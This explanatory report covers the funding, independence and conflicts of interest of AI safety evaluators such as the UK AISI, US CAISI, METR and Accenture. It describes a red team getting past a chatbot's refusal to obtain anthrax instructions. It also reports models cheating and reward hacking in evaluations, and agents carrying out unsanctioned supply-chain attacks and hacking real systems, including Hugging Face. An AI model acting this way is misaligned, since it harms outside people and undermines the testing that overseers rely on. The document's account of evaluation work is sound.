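# How governments fund and respond to independent AI safety evaluators

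## What is an independent AI safety evaluator?

An independent AI safety evaluator is an organization outside the AI companies that tests advanced models, checks the companies' safety claims, or investigates incidents. Evaluators mostly focus on frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and on their developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some evaluators are part of a government, while others are nonprofits or businesses. Nearly all need a developer's cooperation, so they are independent to varying degrees.

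A test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, illustrates the work. In spring 2026, four experts there asked a chatbot what they would need to make a weapon from anthrax, and it declined. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts, and it eventually supplied a list of materials and a step-by-step method. The New York Times, whose account The Indian Express reprinted, withheld the model's name for safety reasons. Xander Davies leads the institute's red team, which plays the attacker. He said that when the team succeeds, it shares its results with the company, which attempts a fix and reports back. The team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

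### The five jobs

The anthrax exercise tested safeguards, which are the refusals, filters and monitors that stop a released model from giving dangerous help. Testing safeguards is one of five jobs that evaluators do. They also measure dangerous capabilities, usually with the safeguards switched off, because how much a broken safeguard matters depends on what the model can do.

AISI published a large capability test on 1 December 2026. The test used Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI had built with the US security firm SpecterOps. Each model started with a computer on the network and no login credentials, and its only objective was to gain administrative control of the research systems. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168,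 according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and a model solved it at the first attempt, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

AISI's caveats suggest that its results could overstate or understate what the models can do. No human defenders watched the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. However, a bigger budget or a human steering the model could have improved the results, and AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". The test is good evidence that these models can do original security research unaided, but much weaker evidence of how they would perform against a company with a capable security team. Help Net Security reported that the deputy technology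 chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had the same reservation.

Besides measuring what models can do, evaluators test how they behave as agents, that is, when they have tools and work through many steps on their own. In September 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Updates on AISI's work* that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks that reach a target through software it relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models had. *Updates on AISI's work* also includes a July finding that models had cheated in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations. Gray Swan, a commercial testing startup, measures a related behaviour called reward hacking, in which a model exploits a gap in the scoring to get a high mark without doing the task. The rates it found ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's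 Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Cheating and reward hacking also make capability scores misleading.

Reviewing a developer's safety claims resembles auditing. The developer writes a report arguing that its model's risks are low, and the evaluator judges whether the evidence supports the argument. METR, a US nonprofit, published three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and May 2026. Two concerned the risk of sabotage by the model, and the third concerned automated AI research.

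Evaluators also investigate incidents. In August 2026 METR published an inquiry into how OpenAI's agents had behaved, reasoned and collaborated in a hacking attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Evaluators' own tests can cause incidents too. During a routine cyber evaluation at AISI, agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed this itself, and in October it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack in AISI's own test.

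### How an evaluator runs a test

AISI set out its methods in October 2024, after about a year of work, in the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. It described four techniques:

- **Automated questions and tasks.** A second AI model marks the answers against a rubric that experts have written, and AISI calibrates the marking against human scores.
- **Agent tasks.** The model gets tools and has to complete a multi-step job, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a computer system.
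- **Expert red teaming.** Specialists spend time with the model and probe what it knows and what it will refuse.
- **Human uplift studies.** Researchers compare how well people do a task with the model and with existing tools such as internet search.

Automated tests are cheap to run and cover a lot of ground, but they do not resemble real use, and AISI warned against drawing strong conclusions from them alone. Uplift studies come closest to measuring whether the model makes a would-be attacker more effective, which is the question that matters. But they are slow, and AISI could not run them for every risk.

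AISI's answer was to test in tiers. Light, automated testing takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If it finds something worrying, AISI moves to a standard tier with manual work and some red teaming, and from there to an elevated tier that can last several weeks. However, if the light tests miss a capability, nothing triggers the deeper ones. AISI described these false negatives as an open scientific question.

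Time pressure is greatest in pre-deployment testing, which takes place before the developer releases the model. AISI therefore designs its experiments and drafts the report's structure before it receives the model. This has some of the benefit of preregistration in medicine, because the evaluators commit to a method before they see any results.

AISI also listed what it needs from a developer, who can refuse any of these requests. It asks for a version of the model trained to be helpful without the usual refusals, and for the ability to switch off safeguards and train the model further. It also wants to talk with the developer's own testers and see their internal results. To protect the integrity of its tests, it suggests that the developer guarantee not to log them.

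### Government institutes, nonprofits and firms

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and says it has more than 100 technical staff. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI tests models for national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. In autumn 2026, CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

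Both institutes date from 2023. That year Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. According to The Indian Express, he recalled them saying that the pace of development had surprised even them. His government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce, then in November announced the institute that succeeded it, at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park. The Biden administration announced an American AI Safety Institute at about the same time, and in April 2024 the two bodies agreed to test models jointly. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have followed with similar institutes. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count such bodies in ten countries besides the UK. As priorities changed, the British institute replaced "Safety" in its name with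 "Security" in February 2025, and the American one became CAISI that June.

METR is the best-known nonprofit evaluator. It studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents, and it relies mainly on donations. Apollo Research was also a nonprofit until January 2026, when it became a public benefit corporation, a company with investors and a stated public purpose. Apollo Research (2026) argued that a nonprofit could not meet the growing demand for its work. It specialises in scheming, its term for AI systems that covertly pursue goals their makers did not intend. *About Apollo* states that the organisation ran evaluations for all major labs in 2025. It now also sells a tool for monitoring AI agents, and it planned to offer its products first to companies at the frontier of building or using such agents, so some of the companies it evaluates may also become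 its customers.

Irregular, an Israeli company founded as a business in 2023, runs simulated cyberattacks on frontier models and has contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Calcalist's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits*. OpenAI has cited Irregular's work in several system cards, the documents in which a developer reports a model's test results and risks at release. The company also helps the UK government vet models' cyber capabilities, according to Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security*, so public and private evaluation overlap.

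### Evaluators and regulators

An independent AI safety evaluator can test, report and advise, but the developer may release the model anyway. A regulator, by contrast, can compel a company to hand something over or forbid it to sell a product. A medicines agency, for example, demands trial data and can refuse a licence.

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that the institute (AISI) "is not a regulator", that it will not designate any system as safe, and that it is not responsible for release decisions. A year later, AISI judged the science of evaluation too new to certify that a model was safe. AISI still cannot compel a developer to share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, and giving it that power would take legislation. Its early access to new models lapsed for 17 days in autumn 2026, after the White House reportedly asked developers to withhold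 them.

CAISI also relies on voluntary testing agreements, under which developers give access without a legal duty to do so. AISI describes the evaluator as a "constructive partner" that helps developers strengthen their safeguards, and a developer that expected a penalty for every weakness might show its evaluators less. But voluntary access also makes the evaluator dependent on the company it examines. Sunak argued for the institute on the grounds that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". Voluntary agreements let outsiders do some of the testing, but companies still decide what those outsiders can examine.

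A regulator can also hire an evaluator. The European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, has a contract with METR for technical help in assessing the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

### Four tests of independence

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) requires that evaluators can use their own judgement and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure. It also requires that they can run and repeat their tests, and sustain their work over time. Four questions help to show how far an evaluator meets that standard: who pays, who grants access, who decides on publication, and who appoints the staff.

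METR is independent of AI companies in its funding but not fully in its access to models. It takes no money from these companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers, but it discloses that it uses "significant free tokens" from the companies. Tokens are the units developers use to meter the use of their models. Adan and colleagues treat philanthropic grants as resources the evaluator controls, and a provider's credits as only partly under its control because the provider can withdraw them. By that reasoning, METR controls its budget but only partly controls the tokens it uses for its work. Its dependence on companies varies with the model. METR evaluated DeepSeek's models without company involvement because DeepSeek publishes them for anyone to download.

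Access can also be a problem between evaluators. In a 2025 joint exercise led by Singapore and the UK, Kenya's institute wrote new test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated data into Kiswahili, and its staff were credited as co-authors. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models, and it remains unknown whether Kenya could have repeated the evaluation alone.

AISI publishes a good deal of its research but shares much of it only with certain government agencies and companies. Some secrecy is prudent, since a method for breaking safeguards is itself dangerous. Outsiders may find it harder to judge why a commercial firm withholds information. In tests that Irregular ran, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta compromised real computer systems. When Martin asked whether other clients had had the same problem, the firm declined to go into details while its investigation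 continued (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, 2026). A commercial evaluator can still publish results that reflect badly on a company it has worked with. Gray Swan, which says that it funds its public assessments itself and keeps editorial control, ranked Nvidia's open models among the worst for reward hacking even though it had developed a set of safety tests with Nvidia.

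Appointments matter because evaluators and developers recruit from the same small pool. AISI's vice-chair, Jade Leung, once led the governance team at OpenAI. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. Because AISI is inside a ministry, developers can't choose its leaders, but it is close to the government of the day. Its director, Henry de Zoete, was previously the prime minister's AI adviser. CAISI is even closer to its government's policy. Its tasks include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. To protect its independence, Apollo reserves one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders, and who may put the mission ahead of other considerations.

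## How much do governments spend on testing AI models?

The British government spends about £66 million a year on AISI, and the US government has set aside about $15 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026. An opinion column in Mint calls AISI the best-funded agency in the world for testing advanced models. Neither budget goes entirely to testing, because both bodies also do research and work on technical standards, and AISI gives grants.

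Announcements and press reports contain several other sums. Some of them overlap, and some are only proposals.

| Body | Sum | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | £66 million | One year | Press figure for the annual budget |
| AISI | £240 million | Probably 2026–27 to 2029–30 | Spending Review grant, June 2025 |
| AISI | £120 million | Not stated | Budget announcement, October 2026 |
| CAISI | Up to $10 million | Fiscal 2026 | Appropriation |
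| CAISI | $10 million | Two years | Loan from a federal technology fund |
| CAISI | $28 million | Fiscal 2027 | President's request to Congress |
| CAISI | $20 million a year | Fiscal 2027 to 2032 | House bill, not yet law |
| CAISI | $100 million a year | Fiscal 2027 to 2032 | Withdrawn amendment to that bill |

### How the British figures fit together

The £240 million comes from the Treasury's June 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years. The science department received £2 billion to carry out the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, including £240 million for AISI, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Highways Magazine reported that the £2 billion covers the financial years 2026–27 to 2029–30. If AISI's share covers the same four years, it averages £60 million a year.

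That average is close to the £66 million figure in Mint, so the £66 million is probably one year of the larger total, and adding the two would count the same money twice. The figures do not match exactly, because four years at £66 million would come to £264 million. Spending that varies from year to year or some income from other sources could explain the difference.

The chancellor, John Healey, announced the £120 million a few days before his Budget of 28 October 2026, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) describes it as "additional" money. The Budget repeated the promise, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Together with the £240 million, this brings the total to £360 million.

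However, the Treasury did not say how many years the £120 million would cover, though it did for some other items in the same package, such as £23 million over three years for an institute that studies the economics of AI. If AISI spends the extra money evenly over the three financial years from 2027–28 to 2029–30, its annual budget will rise by £40 million, or two-thirds of the earlier average. A longer period would mean a smaller rise. The £360 million is therefore a poor guide to annual spending and is not comparable with a one-year American figure.

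Two days before the British government outlined its plans for the increase, governments and companies around the world had shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, also pointed to the security incidents that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had caused during testing. Technology companies have less to fear from a bigger AISI than from a bigger regulator, and their trade body, techUK, supported the increase too. It had asked for more AISI funding in its submission to the Treasury, and its *Budget Bytes* (2026) called the result "a welcome win".

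The October package included £40 million, outside AISI's budget, for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents go rogue. Independent evaluators also investigate such incidents, so the British total would be higher if their work were defined broadly enough to include the unit's.

AISI's place in government is also changing, because Andy Burnham's new government decided to disband the science department and move its work into a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Lionel Tarassenko, a crossbench peer, told the House of Lords that any such reorganisation takes 12 months, which he compared to three generations of frontier models. Computer Weekly reported that he asked the government to reassure peers that AISI could keep up its momentum.

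### What CAISI has in 2026

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

The $10 million is a maximum, so NIST, CAISI's parent agency, could have given CAISI less. In the statement that accompanied the 2026 spending law, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, but "up to" $10 million on expanding that work through CAISI. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), from NIST's own budget office, puts CAISI's starting point for the 2027 request at $11 million and does not explain the extra $1 million.

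CAISI also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which Congress created in 2017 to help civilian agencies modernise their technology. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funding for this year at about $15 million, which is the appropriation plus half of the loan. Congress gave the whole fund only $5 million in fiscal 2026.

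A loan is also worth less to CAISI than an appropriation. MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal* (2026) reports that the General Services Administration, which runs the fund, has prioritised full repayment since May 2025 but may accept partial repayment for urgent cybersecurity and modernisation projects. Unless CAISI obtained generous terms, it will have to repay much of the money from later budgets. Its dependable income is closer to $10 million than $15 million.

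### Authorisation, appropriation and H.R. 9363

The US Congress usually funds an agency in two steps. Authorisation permits spending up to a certain sum, and appropriation provides the money. An agency can be authorised to spend a large sum and receive very little. CAISI, by contrast, has received money from Congress for three years without a law that establishes it.

H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would provide that law. The bill, sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026. If it became law, CAISI would be harder for a later administration to abolish, but its budget would not rise until Congress also appropriated more money.

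Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million a year, arguing that CAISI would have too many responsibilities for the lower sum, and then withdrew it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported his explanation that nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI needed. He expected a better estimate by the time the bill was ready for the full House. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire.

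There was also a procedural reason for the $20 million. According to Transformer, House rules stop a newly introduced bill from giving an agency more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which is currently $20 million for CAISI. Transformer's two unnamed sources said the rule had stopped larger amendments before anyone formally introduced them. That does not quite fit Roll Call's account of the public session, in which Obernolte offered his amendment and then withdrew it. Still, the explanation given by the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, is consistent with the ceiling being an obstacle. He said that he wanted a higher figure but that the committee should not "undermine future progress on the bill", which breaching the ceiling might have done.

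Support for more funding crosses party lines, so party politics does not explain the low figure. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have voted for the $100 million. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the same committee that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", though he named no sum in FedScoop's account. At the same hearing, Obernolte repeated that CAISI would need close to $100 million a year, citing the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which OpenAI had disclosed that week.

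The administration had already requested $28 million for CAISI in fiscal 2027, $8 million above the bill's annual limit. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with $20 million CAISI could continue roughly its present work, "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". The bill also orders a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and whether it needs more money and powers, so Congress could reconsider its funding.

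### The undecided budget for fiscal 2027

The $28 million request would more than double CAISI's budget. The same request would cut funding for laboratory programmes at NIST, CAISI's parent agency, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. CAISI's share of the laboratory budget would rise from 1.3% in 2026 to 3.8% in 2027. NIST's other researchers would therefore lose money both to the overall cut and to the increase for AI testing.

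The House plan gives the laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the president wanted, so any large increase for CAISI would again have to come at the expense of other NIST work. The House Appropriations Committee approved the spending bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026).

The Senate's version followed in November. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* puts the bill's total at $81.1 billion, most of it for agencies far larger than NIST. The committee's accompanying *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI among the research fields the bill supports at NIST and its sister agencies.

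Neither version is law. Congress had passed no regular spending bill when the fiscal year began on 1 October, and by mid-November Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate committee, had still not announced when it would debate its drafts. A temporary law funds the government until 11 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026) reported that the law largely keeps military construction spending at 2026 levels. If the same applies to NIST, CAISI entered December with last year's budget.

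### AISI, CAISI and the industry in one currency

AISI's £66 million a year is worth about $89 million, almost six times CAISI's $15 million. Transformer gives the same ratio and adds that AISI has more than three times as many staff. The conversion here uses the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which puts £120 million at $161 million.

The ratio of AISI's budget to CAISI's depends on which American figure is used. Without the loan, AISI has nearly nine times as much as CAISI. If Congress granted the $28 million request and AISI's budget stayed the same, AISI would have about three times as much. Obernolte's $100 million would give CAISI more than AISI has now, but perhaps not more than AISI will have once the extra £120 million arrives.

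Both institutes' budgets are tiny compared with the industry's spending. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count that Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. AISI's annual budget is about 0.012% of that sum, and CAISI's is about 0.002%.

These percentages are easy to misread because capital spending pays for data centres, chips and other equipment, some of which have little to do with frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models the institutes test most often, are also not among the four companies. Testing costs need not grow in line with data centre costs, because one evaluation of a model is useful however many people use it. CAISI carried out its 40-odd evaluations on an appropriation of about $10 million a year. Comparing the public institutes' budgets with what developers spend on testing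 their own models would be fairer, and would show whether the institutes can keep up with the companies' internal teams.

### What the money buys

Of everything a public evaluator has to pay for, skilled people are the hardest to get. Kratsios told Congress that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. His solution was to hire them for "tours of duty", or limited periods of government work. That would bring in people who know how developers build and test models, but many of them would expect to return to the industry they were testing.

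AISI has somewhat less than twice as much money per employee as CAISI, based on Transformer's two ratios. It doesn't necessarily pay better, because its budget also covers computing power and grants.

Running a single test can cost very little, as in the Zero Energy exercise, but AISI spent five months preparing that test. AISI will need harder tests for the next models, and each will again take specialists months to prepare. Evaluators therefore need a steady budget more than a single large grant. Computing costs are higher for work that needs many runs, such as automated attacks on safeguards. Evaluators also need secure premises and computers to protect unreleased models and their own attack methods.

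The extra $17 million for CAISI in the 2027 request would pay for tests of commercial models for cyber, chemical and biological threats, and for studies of the leading Chinese models and of how fast AI is progressing. According to Gates and Szakal, the money is also meant to speed up the adoption of American AI abroad. An institute that promotes American models has some reason to play down their faults, and the request does not show how the money would be split between promotion and testing.

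Grants let the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) draw on researchers it could not hire. In March 2025 the government opened a £5 million Challenge Fund for outside work on subjects such as AI misuse and the protection of critical systems. AISI says its grant funding is more than £15 million.

### Company money in the Alignment Project

AISI's best-known grant programme is the Alignment Project, which pays for research on how to make advanced AI systems act as their makers intend. It began with £15 million and partners including Anthropic, Amazon and Canada's AI safety institute, according to Greenberg's *UK AI Security Institute Launches New £15M Project*. By the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026, it had £27 million for about 60 projects, an average of about £450,000 each. Researchers can receive up to £1 million, the UK government said at the launch. They can also get computing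 power and mentoring from AISI's scientists.

OpenAI and Microsoft joined as funders at the time of the summit. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists the other backers as including Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, Australia's AI Safety Institute and two British public research funders. Several charities and investors also contribute. The article gives the total but not each backer's share.

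This arrangement creates a conflict of interest because AISI tests models from OpenAI and Anthropic while leading a research programme that both companies help fund. AISI might hesitate to embarrass a company whose withdrawal would leave researchers without grants. The companies could also steer the programme towards research that improves their products and away from research that might justify restrictions on them. This could happen without the companies interfering with any result, since applicants who know who the funders are may propose less contentious subjects.

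The conflict looks modest, however. The project's money goes to outside researchers, not to AISI's testing teams. Companies supplied only part of the £27 million, and the full amount is less than half of AISI's budget for one year. The funders include competing companies and several public bodies, so no single company can easily set the agenda. The project also has an expert advisory board that includes the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Shafi Goldwasser.

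There is also a good argument for taking developers' money, since they profit from alignment research and can reasonably be expected to pay for some of it. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said that the field needs "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". The teams' independence in practice depends on who selects the projects, whether a funder can withdraw halfway through, and whether funders see results before publication. The government could remove most of the doubt about their independence by publishing the rules on these points and each company's contribution.

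A newer British project relies much more heavily on companies. The October package included £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will support the lab with up to £200 million in credits, which it can spend only on their models and whose value depends on the prices the two companies set. The lab will not evaluate frontier models, so the credits do not directly compromise AISI's tests, but the government that runs AISI would have more to lose from a dispute with either company.

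## Who pays evaluators outside government, and does it affect their findings?

Evaluators outside government rely on donations, fees from the developers they test, government grants and contracts, and free use of developers' models. Any of these could influence their findings. The risk is greatest when a developer chooses the evaluator, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. The best evidence for this comes from other industries, because AI evaluation is too new to have produced much.

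| Source of money | Example | Who can withdraw it | How it could bias a finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | METR's donors | The donor | Donors may own shares in AI companies or hold strong views about the risks |
| Developers' fees | Anthropic's payments to Accenture | The developer under test | The evaluator may soften a finding to keep its client |
| Government grants and contracts | METR's contract with the European AI Office | The ministry or agency | Officials may want results that suit their policy |
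| Free access and credits | METR's tokens from developers | The developer under test | The evaluator may fear losing the models it needs for its work |

### How METR pays for its work

METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments. Its first large institutional grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at the conference organisation TED. Longterm Wiki, an unofficial reference site, puts METR's share at $17 million of the $38 million for a joint project with the research organisation RAND. METR's other listed donors include foundations such as Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's. METR does not say how much each donor gave.

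Governments also contribute to METR. AISI supports it, and the contract with the European AI Office provides a small part of its income. Both bodies have an interest in METR's findings, but neither sells the models it tests.

METR argues in *Why donate?* that a wide range of independent donors keeps its evaluations trustworthy, and that independent money lets it pursue the most promising research. Relying on donors is expensive, however, because METR has to compete with AI companies for staff without accepting their money. METR's founder, posting as elizabethbarnes in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, explained that it needs people who understand the latest safety research and might otherwise work for a developer.

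METR uses the free tokens that developers give it for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Several developers also let it use their models when it is not evaluating them, as elizabethbarnes noted. A developer that withdrew this help would therefore disrupt more than one assessment. METR's website lists 22 risk assessments and model evaluations and labels 19 of them partnerships with a company, so METR needs developers' cooperation for most of this work.

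That dependence has not stopped METR from criticising a developer. In early 2026 Anthropic, which supplies METR with tokens, argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research and development. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the company's report did not adequately support this claim. METR was assessing Anthropic's argument and did not find that the risk was high.

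Anthropic did not end the relationship. Five months later, *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that a METR team would have nearly the same access as an employee. By then Anthropic had publicly promised to admit outside evaluators, and dropping its best-known critic would have looked bad. A less prominent evaluator might not have the same protection.

Critics of METR worry more about its personal ties to AI companies than about fees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre it shares with some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the standards for financial auditors. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has also questioned METR's independence because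 of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

METR commits to reducing conflicts of interest where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports. Disclosure helps readers decide how much to trust a report, but it does not make a reviewer more willing to criticise a friend's work.

### Donors can have interests too

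A donor who owns shares in an AI company may gain or lose from an evaluation even if the company does not fund the evaluator. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds that AEF-1, an independence standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, allows donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. As worded on its funding page, METR's ban on donations from frontier developers' employees does not mention investors.

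Donors could also push findings in the opposite direction. Many AI safety donors give because they consider advanced AI dangerous, and an evaluator that kept reporting low risks might find it harder to raise money. Like the companies that fund the Alignment Project, donors could influence findings without interfering.

A broad range of donors reduces both risks, but not every nonprofit has one. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI and runs capability benchmarks, received $22.7 million in general support from one donor, Coefficient Giving, in October 2026. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists every donation of $70,000 or more, so outsiders can at least see how much it depends on one source. METR could answer some of its critics with little effort by publishing the same information about its own donors.

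### Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that the consulting firm Accenture would evaluate Anthropic's models from inside the company. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work, which includes testing safeguards and trying to make the models misbehave. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year each, more than twice AISI's annual budget.

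The $1 billion is an expected investment, and some of Anthropic's share may not be fees to Accenture. But Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluations. Anthropic said it does so because the work is urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

Accenture has another reason to avoid upsetting Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group to help other firms adopt Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called Accenture's use of the coding tool Claude Code "our largest ever deployment", according to iTnews' *Accenture to train 30,000 staff on Anthropic's Claude*. Accenture is therefore a customer of the company it evaluates, and it sells services built on that company's models. If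 it found a serious fault in Claude, its consulting business could suffer.

Accenture also plans to evaluate other developers. Some of the same problems could arise in those evaluations, because Accenture agreed a similar training deal with OpenAI a week before its deal with Anthropic.

Anthropic's published terms rule out some conflicts of interest by barring evaluators from owning shares in the company they evaluate or depending on it financially or operationally, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* also reports. Accenture has many other clients and could probably survive losing Anthropic, but it could still want to keep a valuable client.

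More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, proposed stricter rules in a letter published the day Anthropic announced the arrangement. They wrote that, as minimum conditions for independence, evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier AI companies and should accept no reward that depends on their findings. Accenture's work with Claude appears to break the first condition.

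Financial auditing offers a precedent for the stricter approach. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars auditors of American public companies from selling those companies certain other services, which might be worth more than the audit. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues argue in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that AI evaluators likewise should not sell advice to companies they evaluate or offer to fix the faults they find. They also argue that people should not take part in an evaluation if they or their immediate family hold shares in the company.

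The Accenture arrangement still has advantages. Accenture can supply staff quickly, and it knows how businesses use AI, which a small research nonprofit may not. The agreement is also not exclusive. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*, Anthropic plans to try several evaluators under different funding arrangements and was discussing a pilot in which METR would use its own money. If METR and Accenture examined the same questions and both published their results, readers could see whether the paid evaluator was more lenient.

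### How payment could bias a finding

A developer can influence a result before testing starts by choosing an evaluator it expects to be lenient. This gives evaluators a reason to earn a reputation for being easy to work with. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor, and calls for auditors to disclose their financial relationships.

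The hope of repeat business affects evaluators who already have a contract. Leading developers release a new model roughly every two months, so one customer can provide steady work. There are few such customers, and losing one is costly. Evaluators could also hope for a job with the developer. Bak-Coleman points out that AEF-1's employment check doesn't cover pending job offers, recent employment or past consulting. Brundage and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period for people who move between a developer and an auditor, in either direction.

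A narrow scope can mislead readers even when everyone involved is honest. An evaluator might accurately report that a model refused to help with biological weapons, when the developer never asked for tests on cyberattacks or allowed too little time for them. Readers who see only the reassuring headline may assume that the model is safe in general.

If a developer can keep bad results private, the published evaluations will be more favorable than the full set, even if each is accurate. Brundage and colleagues observe that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether someone softened or withheld a negative finding. Anthropic still requires evaluators with its lowest level of access to get approval before publishing, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

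A developer can narrow an evaluator's scope or delay its report by controlling access, even if it doesn't pay the evaluator. Donations therefore protect METR from some of these pressures but not all.

### Evidence from credit ratings and pollution audits

People who warn against letting companies pay for their own assessments often cite credit rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid these agencies to rate securities, including those backed by risky mortgages. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Agencies gave top ratings to securities that later collapsed in value. But this history doesn't show how much of the error came from the fees, since the agencies could also have honestly misjudged the housing market.

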